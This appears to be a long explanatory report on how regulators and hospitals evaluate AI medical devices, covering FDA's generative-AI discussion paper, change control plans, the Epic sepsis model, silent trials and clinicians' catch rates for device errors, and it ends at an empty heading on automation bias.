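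### FDA's ideas for generative devices

Generative AI produces text or other open-ended output, so there is often no single right answer to compare it with. On 18 August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on how it might evaluate such devices. FDA states on the paper's web page that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no policy change and sets no expectations for the evidence in future applications.

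FDA proposes to assess risk on two axes. One is how independently the device acts, and the other is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes four positions on the first axis. To see how they differ, suppose the manufacturer of the example device adds a language model that reacts to each flag:

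| Position | What the invented add-on does |
|---|---|
| Informational, non-directive | Writes "possible collapsed lung, right side" |
| Informational, action-directing | Writes "see this patient immediately" |
| Action-taking, supervised | Prepares an order for a second X-ray, which a doctor confirms |
| Action-taking, fully autonomous | Orders the second X-ray itself |

The second axis can matter more than the first. An autonomous prescription of antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would carry less risk than an autonomous order for clot-dissolving treatment in a stroke. A device that only gives advice can also rank high. The consultancy Innolitics, in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), compares two of FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low on the grid, while telling someone how to adjust their insulin is high.

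The boundaries are less clear than the grid suggests. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) reports that FDA treats directiveness as a matter of degree, and that an output can become more directive by becoming more specific or personal, even if it avoids words such as "recommend". Adding "talk to your doctor" does not necessarily make the output less directive. A conversation can also begin with general information and end in instructions. A measurement that gives no instructions can still be risky if its users cannot tell whether it is right.

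The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, objects in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that manufacturers and reviewers have no consistent basis for placing a device on either axis. It asks for objective criteria and worked examples. It also fears that small differences in description could lead to large differences in regulation, so that companies design devices to fit the regulatory boundaries instead of addressing the risk. The Chamber's members would benefit from lighter rules, but its point about consistency is fair, because two careful reviewers could easily disagree about where to place "possible collapsed lung, needs prompt review". In *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the law firm Covington notes that FDA also does not specify how much evidence each part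 of the grid would require.

### Benchmarking and clinical confirmation

FDA models the tests on how medicine examines doctors, first with standard examinations and then in supervised practice. The equivalent of the examinations is benchmarking, which tests the device outside clinical care on reusable sets of tasks. Innolitics lists ten elements. Three concern safety, such as recognising an emergency and admitting uncertainty. Four concern clinical proficiency, including knowledge, information gathering, calculation and communication. Two concern whether performance holds up across repeated runs, rephrased questions and different groups of patients. The tenth applies to devices that perform tasks in several steps.

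A device fails the escalation test if it sends everyone to the emergency department or if it sends nobody, and it also fails if it refuses too many reasonable requests. The manufacturer would specify the tests, scoring rules, judges and acceptance criteria in advance. It would test the finished device, not just the general-purpose model inside it, because the instructions, information sources and interface all affect the output. Public benchmarks are a weaker test because their questions may have been in the model's training data.

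Clinical confirmation would follow benchmarking and could take five forms. Innolitics lists them in order of increasing rigour and patient exposure. The limitations in the last column follow from the designs.

| Form | What happens | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The device processes stored inputs from real patients | No user responds to the output |
| Shadow deployment (a silent trial) | The device runs on live cases, with its output hidden from those giving care | Nobody can misuse or correct the output |
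| Standardized patient interactions | Trained actors play patients | Actors may be clearer and more cooperative than sick people |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians assess real cases, sometimes blinded | The result depends on the judges |
| Prospective study | People use the device under a study plan, sometimes with random assignment | It is slow and expensive, and errors can reach patients |

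FDA suggests that not every device would need a prospective study. That seems reasonable for a low-risk device, but the first two forms cannot show how the human-AI team performs. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that FDA itself regards the team as the relevant unit to evaluate for some uses.

The choice of comparator may matter even more. FDA mentions comparing a device with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or with a median practicing clinician. A device that matches the median clinician would be an improvement for a patient who would otherwise wait until morning for a specialist. It would possibly be a step down for a patient whose specialist is already present, since about half of clinicians are better than the median. FDA asks whether it should sometimes compare a device with the care patients would get without it, which could be a delayed review or nothing. A device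 used both with and without a specialist present would probably need more than one comparator.

Lenz says that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation under new names. She finds the methods reasonable but thinks FDA skipped the earlier question of how a manufacturer should write design inputs for a device whose outputs vary. Without design inputs, the manufacturer has little from which to derive acceptance criteria. The Chamber of Commerce also dislikes the term "competency", which could suggest a general, human-like ability, and prefers tests of the specific tasks a device is meant to perform.

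### When an AI judges the AI

Scoring open-ended output takes a lot of expert time, so FDA considers whether another language model could do some of the judging. It wants adjudicators to be independent of both the device's manufacturer and the developer of the underlying model. According to Innolitics, FDA writes that these expectations "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM". Innolitics, which sells the service of building AI judges, takes this to mean that FDA would accept one that is independent and qualified. The firm adds that people should validate the judge on a sample they have scored themselves. This is sensible, but it may be the firm's own advice and not FDA's.

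An AI judge can pass a simple test and still miss every serious error. In 2024, Innolitics proposed that engineers and radiologists audit an AI judge against acceptance rates above 95%. If that means they must agree with more than 95% of its verdicts, a judge that approved every message could pass. Suppose the add-on writes 1,000 messages, of which 20 contain a serious error. The auditors would agree with 980 of the judge's verdicts, or 98%, even though it missed all 20 errors.

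The total number of errors an AI judge reports can also be misleading. Suppose the judge has the same blind spots as the add-on, so it catches only 10 of the 20 faulty messages, and it wrongly rejects 10 good ones. It would report 20 errors, the true number, even though half of its rejections were wrong and it missed half of the serious errors. Clinicians would have to check both the rejected and the approved messages. If they read all 20 rejected messages and a random 200 of the 980 approved ones, they would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one of the 10 errors the judge missed. Choosing a judge from a different company reduces the risk of shared blind spots but doesn't remove it, since the developers may have trained both models on much of the same text.

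### Checks before irreversible actions

Agentic devices plan and carry out a series of steps, often with other software, so small error rates add up. If each of ten steps is right 99% of the time and nothing corrects a mistake, the whole series is right only about 90% of the time. FDA's benchmarking element for these devices covers safe planning, recognising errors in the tools they use, and human checkpoints before irreversible actions.

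A doctor can cancel an order for a second X-ray before the patient has it, but can't undo the insertion of a chest drain. If the example add-on could request a drain, a doctor should look at the X-ray and confirm the patient's identity before the request goes out. An "approve" button is a weak checkpoint if it appears after the device has called the surgical team to the bedside. The test should include wrong requests to see whether the doctor stops them.

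It is uncertain how much of this will become policy. FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. It compares the process with that for earlier AI devices, where key guidance came years after a 2019 discussion paper.

### An update is a new release

An updated device should be tested as if it were new, because the old results apply only to the old version and improving performance in one area often worsens it in another. But submitting a full application to FDA for every retraining would be slow and could leave patients with a worse version for longer than necessary. FDA addresses this problem with the predetermined change control plan (PCCP).

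FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts:

- **Description of modifications:** the specific changes that the manufacturer plans to make.
- **Modification protocol:** how it will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate the performance and introduce the update.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

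FDA reviews the manufacturer's plan for changes to a device with the application for the device. If FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application for each one. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes an August 2025 version of the guidance, which follows the same process and covers when a change still requires a new submission.

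If a plan's protocol is as vague as "We will retrain the model and confirm that it still works", the manufacturer could approve almost anything. According to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024), FDA asked for predefined criteria in its 2024 draft on PCCPs for medical devices in general. For plans with several changes, it also asked for a table showing which parts of the protocol apply to each change. Some changes appear unsuited to a plan. In its summary of the draft, the consultancy The FDA Group lists new patient populations, changes that address safety problems or recalls, and most changes that may need new clinical data.

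The approval therefore happens at two levels. FDA approves the plan once, and a named person at the manufacturer approves each update against it. For the example device, the checks could look like this:

| Change | Checks to repeat | Likely route |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on more X-rays of the same kind | Data and label checks, independent test, patient groups, stress tests | The plan, if it lists the change and the device meets every criterion |
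| A new model of X-ray machine | The same, with enough collapsed lungs from that machine | The plan, if it covers such machines |
| A redesigned alert | Usability, and a multi-reader study if the alert could alter how radiologists read | A separate assessment of whether FDA needs to review it |
| Use in children | All of them | A new submission |

Not every change outside the plan requires a new application. For a 510(k) device, the usual test is whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or makes a major difference to the intended use.

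### A retraining that helps most patients

Suppose the manufacturer retrains the example device on newer X-rays, as its plan allows. Many of these come from patients with emphysema, a lung disease that can leave large pockets of air. The pockets can look like a collapsed lung, and the model learns to disregard them. Unfortunately, it also begins to disregard some real collapsed lungs in the same patients. The results on the test set are:

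| Collapsed lungs found | Old version | New version | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with emphysema | 45 of 50 (90%) | 40 of 50 (80%) | 85% |
| Other patients | 135 of 150 (90%) | 146 of 150 (97%) | 85% |
| All patients | 180 of 200 (90%) | 186 of 200 (93%) | 90% |

Specificity stays at 95%. The new version fails the preset limit for patients with emphysema, so the plan does not permit its release, although a manufacturer that looked only at the totals would release it.

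The new version would flag about 31 more of the 1,040 collapsed lungs the hospital sees each year, which is a real argument for releasing it despite the fault. But that net gain combines about 57 more flags among other patients with 26 fewer among patients with emphysema, who often have little lung capacity to spare. The team might also be able to build a better version from these two. If it can repair the fault in three months, keeping the old version until then would mean about 8 fewer flags overall, and the radiologist reads those X-rays anyway. If a repair were impossible, the argument for release would be stronger, but FDA would have to consider it. The manufacturer can't lower the limit to 80% by itself, because the limit is part of what FDA authorised.

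A device that still found 90% of collapsed lungs in this group would find 40 or fewer out of 50 only about one time in forty, so the result could be bad luck, but probably isn't. The test is more likely to make the opposite error and pass a version that should fail. A version that really finds 80% would reach the required 43 out of 50 about 19% of the time. If the team makes three such versions and tests them all on the same 50 cases, the chance that at least one passes could rise to about 47%. After a failure, the team should therefore test the repaired version on new cases as well as the old ones.

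The team should also compare the versions case by case. If the old version found 45 collapsed lungs and the new one finds 40, the new version may have missed 5 that the old one found, or missed 10 of them and found 5 others. A radiologist who examines the newly missed cases may recognise what they have in common, which can't be seen from the percentages.

### When a supplier changes the model

A PCCP is based on the assumption that the manufacturer decides when the device changes. That may not be true of a device built on another company's general-purpose model, often called a foundation model. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier can update it, and the device may then behave differently even though the manufacturer has changed nothing.

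FDA has not decided how to treat such changes. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes options ranging from documenting the change in the manufacturer's own quality system to obtaining FDA authorisation before it takes effect. A PCCP could cover some updates, but Hall Render points out that the plan has to describe changes in advance, and that a manufacturer can hardly describe how another company will change its own model. The manufacturer can, however, specify the tests that any new version must pass.

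The most useful protection is a contract that requires the supplier to keep the old version running while the manufacturer tests the new one. The manufacturer can then decide when to switch, as it would for any other release. Innolitics recommends negotiating this term along with notice of changes. The supplier may eventually withdraw the old version, so the contract should allow enough time for a full set of tests.

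The manufacturer can also look for unannounced changes by running the same cases every night, as Innolitics suggested to FDA in 2024. If a change affects 1% of cases, a fixed set of 50 has about a 39% chance of including at least one affected case, and a set of 200 about 87%. Generative models can give different answers to the same question, so the manufacturer first has to learn how much the output normally varies. Even a perfect nightly test finds a change only after it has happened, and patients may already have received the new output that day.

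FDA is also considering voluntary "master files", in which a supplier would give the agency confidential information about its model, including the model's known failures and the supplier's commitments on updates. With the supplier's permission, manufacturers could refer to the file in their own applications, giving reviewers information that the manufacturers may never see. The file would not count as approval of the model for any medical use, and the manufacturer would still have to show that the finished device is safe and effective.

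## What should a hospital check before the device goes live?

A hospital's X-ray machines, patients, stored data and staff routines may all differ from those in the manufacturer's tests, and any of these differences can make a device perform poorly even if it was rightly authorised.

A hospital should check that the device works with its own scanners and data fields. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of medical AI after the development stage, and in one of them the false alarms varied with the make of scanner. Mismatched data fields can do as much damage. For example, some hospitals record lactate, a blood value that often rises in sepsis, in millimoles per litre and others in milligrams per decilitre. A normal value of 1 millimole per litre is 9 milligrams per decilitre, so a device that expects millimoles but receives milligrams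 could score a healthy patient as severely ill.

A device can be less useful for a different group of patients even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If an outpatient clinic bought the example device and only 2 in 1,000 of the clinic's X-rays showed a collapsed lung, about one flag in 29 would be right, compared with roughly one in four at the hospital (all figures for the device are illustrative).

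### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018, Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, released a sepsis prediction model that hundreds of US hospitals adopted. Researchers at the University of Michigan later tested it on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and published the results in 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%). It raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%), and about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. An alert could have helped most when a septic patient had not received antibiotics in time, and the model identified only 183 such patients.

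The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, attributes the gap to how Epic identified sepsis cases and dated their onset. Epic counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and billing practices vary between hospitals. It also dated onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team disregarded scores from after that moment, since a warning is of little use once the doctor has begun treatment.

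Tests of Epic's sepsis model at other hospitals produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The model performed about as well as Epic had reported at some hospitals and worse than chance at others, and no hospital could tell how well it would perform there without running its own test.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. This version is trained on each hospital's own records and uses a published clinical definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. It beat the old version at every site, with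 AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. At an alert threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version.

Hospitals still needed very different alert thresholds to catch that 60%. Michigan had to set its threshold at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases.

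The model's performance also depended on hospital workflow. In a patient's first hour, the new version gives reliable scores only if the result of a complete blood count, a routine laboratory test, is back. At Michigan, 30% of the sepsis patients met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and before the result arrived, so the researchers excluded them. Counting them as missed lowers the share of Michigan's sepsis cases that the model caught from 60% to about 42%. Faster laboratory results might help these patients more than a better model.

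Epic counted 95 health care organisations, with 731 hospitals, that used the new version in August 2025. More than 100 organisations still used the old one.

### From installation to wider use

A hospital can find most such problems before they affect patients if it introduces the device in steps and gives one person the power to stop each step. For the example device, the sequence could look like this:

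| Step | What staff do | Who approves | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation and data mapping | Send 50 known X-rays through the hospital's systems | Head of imaging IT | Any flag in the wrong patient's file, or any unreadable image that comes back blank |
| Retrospective test | Run the device on 140 past collapsed lungs and 1,000 other X-rays | Chest radiologist with no part in the purchase | Fewer than 119 collapsed lungs flagged (85%), or more than 6% false alarms |
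| Silent trial | Run it on live X-rays for seven weeks with the output hidden | The same radiologist, with a statistician | Fewer than 85% of collapsed lungs flagged, or more than 60 false alarms a week |
| Staff training | Give every user practice cases, including wrong flags | Head of radiology | A user who confuses "nothing found" with "not analysed" gets no access |
| Limited launch | Show the output in the emergency department for four weeks | Clinical safety lead | Any harmful delay or missed case that staff trace to the device |
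| Wider use | Add one department at a time | Hospital AI committee | Any unresolved fault from the limited launch |

The 50 X-rays for the data-mapping test should include some that are easy to mishandle, such as a side view, a child's chest X-ray and X-rays of two patients with the same name. The test checks whether the right image reaches the device and the right answer comes back, so the staff don't need to know how to read an X-ray.

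The retrospective test is fast because it uses images from past patients. Its weakness is that stored images may reach the device by a different route from live ones, and may come from machines the hospital has since replaced. A hospital can check the route by sending the same 100 images to the device from both the archive and the live system. If the outputs differ, something along the way has changed the images.

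### How a silent trial works

During a silent trial, the device's hidden output goes to a separate file, and researchers later compare it with what the patients turned out to have.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes an early example of a model failing badly at this step. The model used ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which ones would need surgery. It had an AUC of 0.90 on stored images, but 0.50 in a silent trial on 523 kidneys, because it flagged every kidney. This also gave it a sensitivity of 100%, so checking sensitivity alone would not have revealed the failure.

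The team suspected that the poor results came from differences in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and more often had the blockage on the right side. But adding age and side to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51. The file format caused most of the problem. The training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and once the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to about 0.85. The researchers then added the silent-trial data to the training set, retrained the model, and ran a second trial on 711 new kidneys, in which the AUC reached 0.91.

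They also checked for bias by sex, ultrasound machine and postal code, and reported a sensitivity above 90% in every group. Sensitivity was 100% for girls, but the second trial included only 6 obstructed kidneys from girls. A model with a true sensitivity of 70% would still have about a 12% chance of catching all 6.

El Arab and colleagues also found that good results on past data frequently did not hold up on new patients or at new sites. Exceptions included a model whose performance stayed stable in a silent run, with its output hidden from clinicians. Only a few of the 18 studies they reviewed used silent runs, and they conclude that the methods are not yet standardized. *DEPLOYR* reports silent runs of 12 models at Stanford Health Care and argues that hospitals need this step because performance on live patients varies.

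### A silent trial at seven NHS trusts

A silent trial can also help a hospital choose its settings. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026) ran an authorised chest X-ray device from Annalise.ai at seven NHS trusts in Greater Manchester. The device can detect 124 findings, and each hospital has to decide which of them move an X-ray up the reporting queue. Hospitals cannot rely on the manufacturer's tests to make this choice, which affects an important part of how the device behaves.

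The silent run covered 13,802 X-rays that family doctors had requested in June and July 2024. Few of the patients would have had lung cancer, and identifying them would have taken a long time. The team therefore measured sensitivity on 1,282 older X-rays from patients with confirmed lung cancer, and used the silent run to estimate the workload.

| Findings that trigger priority | Known cancers flagged | Family doctors' X-rays flagged |
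|---|---|---|
| 18 | 90.8% | 10.8% |
| 32 | 95.9% | 21.6% |
| 41 | 97.3% | 37.9% |

Increasing the number of findings from 18 to 32 would put about 1,500 more X-rays in the fast queue and catch about 7 more cancers. Increasing it from 32 to 41 would add another 2,250 X-rays and catch about 2 more cancers. The clinicians chose 32, which looks like a sensible compromise.

These cancer counts assume that 1% of the family doctors' X-rays showed a detectable cancer, because nobody established which patients in the silent run had the disease. The estimated specificity of 79% would hardly change if the true share were 0.5% or 2%. The predictive value of 99.95% for unflagged X-rays is less impressive than it sounds, because a device that flagged nothing would score 99%.

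A more serious limit is that the 95.9% sensitivity leaves out cancers that radiologists had overlooked, because the archive included only cancers where the original report had described an abnormality. A second reader would matter most for patients with those overlooked cancers. Staff of Annalise.ai and of Sectra, whose platform delivered the device, co-wrote the paper.

The trusts ran the trial as a service evaluation, which did not need formal ethics approval. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* says that silent studies run as research in the United States typically qualify for expedited review by an ethics board, which also has to assess whether the software is a medical device.

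### What silence hides

Nobody acts on the device's output in a silent trial, so the trial cannot show whether acting on it would help. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that silent running can suggest that a device will reduce workload and reporting time, but cannot directly establish it. The example device might correctly flag 18 of 20 collapsed lungs a week during the silent trial and still bring no benefit in use, if radiologists already open those X-rays within minutes. It might also do harm once radiologists can see its output, if they hurry through the unflagged images. A multi-reader study gives some warning of this harm, but under artificial conditions.

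A silent trial also prevents the device from influencing the outcomes used to score it. Wong and colleagues tested the second Epic model after launch, when its alerts could already prompt doctors to order antibiotics and cultures. Those orders were part of the study's definition of sepsis, so an alert could make a patient more likely to be counted as having it. The researchers found no sign that sepsis rates had changed, which makes a large effect less likely. They would have preferred to test both models silently, but by then the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. A hospital that wants a silent trial therefore has to run it before staff rely on the device.

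Hiding the device's output also raises an ethical problem, because the output will eventually include a correct flag on a patient whose condition the doctors missed. If researchers open the file only at the end of the seven weeks, they will find that patient too late. The hospital could have a radiologist outside the treating team review, on the same day, every flag that conflicts with the written report. If she finds a collapsed lung, she calls the ward. The case still counts in the trial as one that the device found and the first reader missed, so the call has very little effect on the results.

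### How long should the trial last?

The length depends on the number of patients with the condition. To estimate a sensitivity p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, a hospital needs about

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

patients who have it. For a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of 5 percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.90 × 0.10 / 0.0025, or about 139. The example hospital sees 20 collapsed lungs a week, so it needs seven weeks, which would give it 140. With the limit of 119 out of 140 from the table above, a device that still finds 90% would fail by bad luck about 2% of the time. One that had dropped to 80% would pass about 8% of the time.

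Checking for bias takes longer. If a quarter of the patients with a collapsed lung also have emphysema, the hospital sees 5 of them a week and needs 28 weeks to measure the device's sensitivity in this group as precisely as in all patients with a collapsed lung.

A smaller hospital might take 100 chest X-rays a week, of which 2 show a collapsed lung. It would need 70 weeks, or about 16 months, to collect 140 cases, and the manufacturer might well have updated the device by then. After seven weeks it would have 14 cases. If the device flagged 13 of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 99%.

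Such a short trial is still worth running, because it can reveal a severe failure. Suppose the small hospital stops if the device flags fewer than 11 of the 14 collapsed lungs. A device with a sensitivity of 90% would pass about 96% of the time, while one whose sensitivity had dropped to 50% because of a wrong file format would pass only about 3% of the time. But a device with a sensitivity of 75% would pass about half the time. The false alarm rate is much easier to measure, since the same seven weeks provide 686 X-rays without a collapsed lung, enough to estimate a specificity of 95% to within about 1.6 percentage points.

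The small hospital's archive is its best source of cases for measuring sensitivity. The past 16 months of X-rays should contain the 139 cases it needs, so the silent trial only has to confirm that the device behaves the same way on live images.

### Training and the limited launch

*Multisite implementation of a workflow-integrated machine learning system* describes the phased launch in five emergency departments of a system that estimates COVID-19 patients' risk of deterioration. The system began running silently on 25 November 2020. Clinicians in the first department could see its output from 8 December, and the other departments followed one at a time until 23 February 2021. Before each department's launch, a clinician from the project trained its clinicians in person on what the model predicted, how well it performed and why their own judgement still mattered.

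The team reported its measures separately for the silent and visible periods, so the two can be compared, but the comparison could mislead because the pandemic was changing from month to month. The departments also started on different dates, and a hospital group in that position can compare departments that have the device with those still waiting for it.

### Who can say no?

Duke Health, a hospital system in North Carolina, has published much of its approval process, which it calls ABCDS Oversight (for "algorithm-based clinical decision support"). *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* describes four phases, beginning with model development and silent evaluation. The process covered 52 models in 2022, according to Duke AI Health's *Duke Authors Introduce Framework for Clinical Algorithm Oversight*. Duke AI Health's *The ABCDS Oversight Committee* lists a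 vice dean for data science and a chief quality officer as co-chairs. The other members include leaders from nursing and innovation and the chairs of three subcommittees: regulation, evaluation, and implementation and monitoring.

A draft form from May 2024, Duke Health's *Real-World Readiness Checkpoint* (2024), lists the evidence that a team may submit before clinical use. It includes:

- results on live data, and a clinical check on a small, representative group of patients
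- an assessment of missing data and of the harm from false positives and false negatives
- a training plan and screenshots of the interface
- a monitoring plan, with criteria for updating or retiring the tool

For algorithms that FDA has already cleared, the form also includes results from a test environment and details of the calibration and configuration. A later review includes a monitoring report on performance, clinical impact and how widely staff have adopted the tool.

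This is close to a full checkpoint, with an item to check, a responsible group, a power to refuse and a record. However, the form sets no passing thresholds. A single threshold is unlikely to suit 52 different models, but Duke could have each team write down, before the silent evaluation, which result would keep its model from going live.

UW Health in Wisconsin also tests models on its own live data and has clinicians review the results, as *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* describes. But its committee does not necessarily oversee AI inside an FDA-approved device if the hospital cannot modify the model and others have measured its performance well. The paper's example is software that looks for diabetic eye disease.

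That exemption saves work for a committee with limited time, but it would probably cover the example device, and the failures described above did not require anyone to modify a model. The kidney model failed because a file format changed, and the Manchester trusts had to choose settings for a device they could not retrain. Duke's approach seems better here, since testing the installation and configuration takes much less work than repeating the manufacturer's whole validation.

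### Hospitals without the staff

Many hospitals skip local testing. Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly introduce sepsis prediction tools without validating them internally, and cite a 2025 survey of US hospitals by Nong and colleagues. A 2026 study reviewed by El Arab and colleagues found that hospitals differed substantially in how they evaluated AI and monitored it after launch. A hospital that has not tested accuracy on its own patients cannot have tested for bias either, because a bias test compares accuracy between groups. Practical obstacles, as well as lack of will, help explain the missing tests. A study of NHS hospitals in the same review identified problems with staffing, contracts, incompatible systems and a shortage of project managers.

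Hospitals can share the work, as the Manchester trusts did. Their team built a spreadsheet that shows how many cancers and ordinary X-rays the device would flag for each choice of findings, and offers it free to NHS hospitals and researchers. Seven small hospitals with 2 collapsed lungs a week each would together reach 139 cases in ten weeks. But the pooled figure can hide a bad installation at one hospital. If the device finds 90% of cases at six of the hospitals and 50% at the seventh, the overall sensitivity is still about 84%. Each hospital therefore needs its own data-mapping test and short silent run, even if a neighbouring hospital does the statistics.

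The manufacturer can also run the test, provided that the hospital chooses the cases and withholds the answers until the device's output is final. A hospital that cannot do even this could wait for results from a hospital with similar patients and the same X-ray machines. It would still have to send 50 of its own X-rays through the system, which should take a radiographer and an IT technician about a day.

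## How well do clinicians catch the device's errors?

Once the example device is in use, it still misses 2 of the hospital's 20 collapsed lungs in an illustrative week. What happens to those two patients depends mostly on the radiologist. The share of the device's errors that she notices and corrects is her catch rate:

errors reaching patients = device errors × (1 − catch rate)

If a device misses two collapsed lungs a week and the radiologist catches 80% of those misses, 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 a week go undetected, or about 21 a year. If she catches 50%, one a week goes undetected, or 52 a year. A more accurate device can leave patients worse off. For example, if a new version misses only one collapsed lung a week, but radiologists trust it more and their catch rate falls from 80% to 50%, then 0.5 a week go undetected, up from 0.4.

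Misses and false alarms have separate catch rates. The radiologist can catch a false alarm by looking at the marked spot and disagreeing, but she has to find a miss without a mark to guide her. The formula also leaves out her own errors. If she wrongly dismisses one of the 18 correct flags, that patient goes untreated even though the device was right.

### Four ways to arrange the review

What a clinician can catch depends on what she sees and when. For the example device, with its 2 misses and 49 false alarms a week, the possibilities are:

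| Arrangement | Misses within reach | False alarms within reach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| She judges first, then sees the output | 2 | 49 | A wrong output can still change her mind |
| She sees the output first | 2 | 49 | The output can steer where she looks |
| She reviews only flagged images | 0 | 49 | Nobody looks for misses |
| The device acts alone | 0 | 0 | Only later care or an audit can reveal an error |

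*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study that used a strict version of judging first. Two radiologists read each mammogram without ever seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had picked it out, so the AI could add suspicious cases but could not lead a radiologist to dismiss one.

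Selective review can include more than the cases a device flags as positive. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* (Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues, 2026) analyses a system that sorts prostate MRI scans. When the system is confident that a scan shows no significant cancer, its output is the final diagnosis. Radiologists receive both the suspected cancers and the doubtful negatives, so they can catch some missed cancers, but not those in scans the system confidently cleared.

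In a 2018 trial with 900 patients, a device checked images for diabetic eye disease, and no specialist reread them at the time. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the device's sensitivity as 87.2% and its specificity as 90.7%. About 13 of every 100 patients with the disease would therefore receive a wrong all-clear, and no clinician would catch the error that day.

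### Why the catch rate falls

Good devices are hard to check because their errors are rare. If ten radiologists share the example hospital's images, each reads about 93 unflagged images a week, and about once every five weeks one of these shows a collapsed lung that the device missed. After several hundred images without a miss, it is natural to treat "unflagged" as "normal", a problem known as verification fatigue. Screening has a similar problem even without AI. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the work as repetitive, with hundreds of images a week, most of them free of cancer.

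Some clinicians also search less when a device is searching for them. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the video when detection software was on. They may have been looking more efficiently, or waiting for the software to mark something.

People defer more when an output is hard to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. A radiologist can check a mark on an X-ray in seconds, but checking a written diagnosis takes nearly as much reasoning as making one. Sánchez suggests this difference may be why AI has helped more with finding things in images than with open-ended diagnosis, though nobody has tested that explanation directly.

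Agreeing with an AI may also look less risky because a doctor who overrules it and turns out to be wrong has to defend the decision, as Allan Tucker, a professor of AI at Brunel University, points out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*. However, in one experiment that Sánchez reviews, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

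### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

A hospital cannot tell from its ordinary records what share of the device's errors its clinicians catch, because a collapsed lung that both the device and the radiologist missed appears there as a correct negative. It can measure that share by planting errors in cases where it knows the correct answer.

For the example device, staff could collect old X-rays on which the device missed a collapsed lung that a CT scan later confirmed. They would mix 4 of these a week into the reading list under fictitious names. The radiologists would know that the list includes such cases, but not which ones, and a coordinator would intercept every report on them before anyone could act on it.

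After ten weeks, the hospital would have 40 planted errors. If it requires the radiologists to catch at least 27, a department that catches 50% of errors in the long run would pass only about 2% of the time, and one that catches 80% would fail about 2% of the time. After 50 weeks, the hospital could estimate a catch rate of 80% to within about 6 percentage points. But each of the ten radiologists would have seen only 20 planted cases, so the margin for an individual would be about 18 points. That is too wide to rank the radiologists reliably, so the method is better suited to judging the department as a whole.

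The planted errors have to stay rare. At 4 a week, the unflagged pile contains 6 collapsed lungs in 937 images instead of 2 in 933, a difference a reader would hardly notice. If a fifth of the images were errors, the reader would soon become more alert and the measured catch rate would be too high. The planted errors also shouldn't be too obvious, since that would inflate every reader's catch rate.

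### Experiments on automation bias

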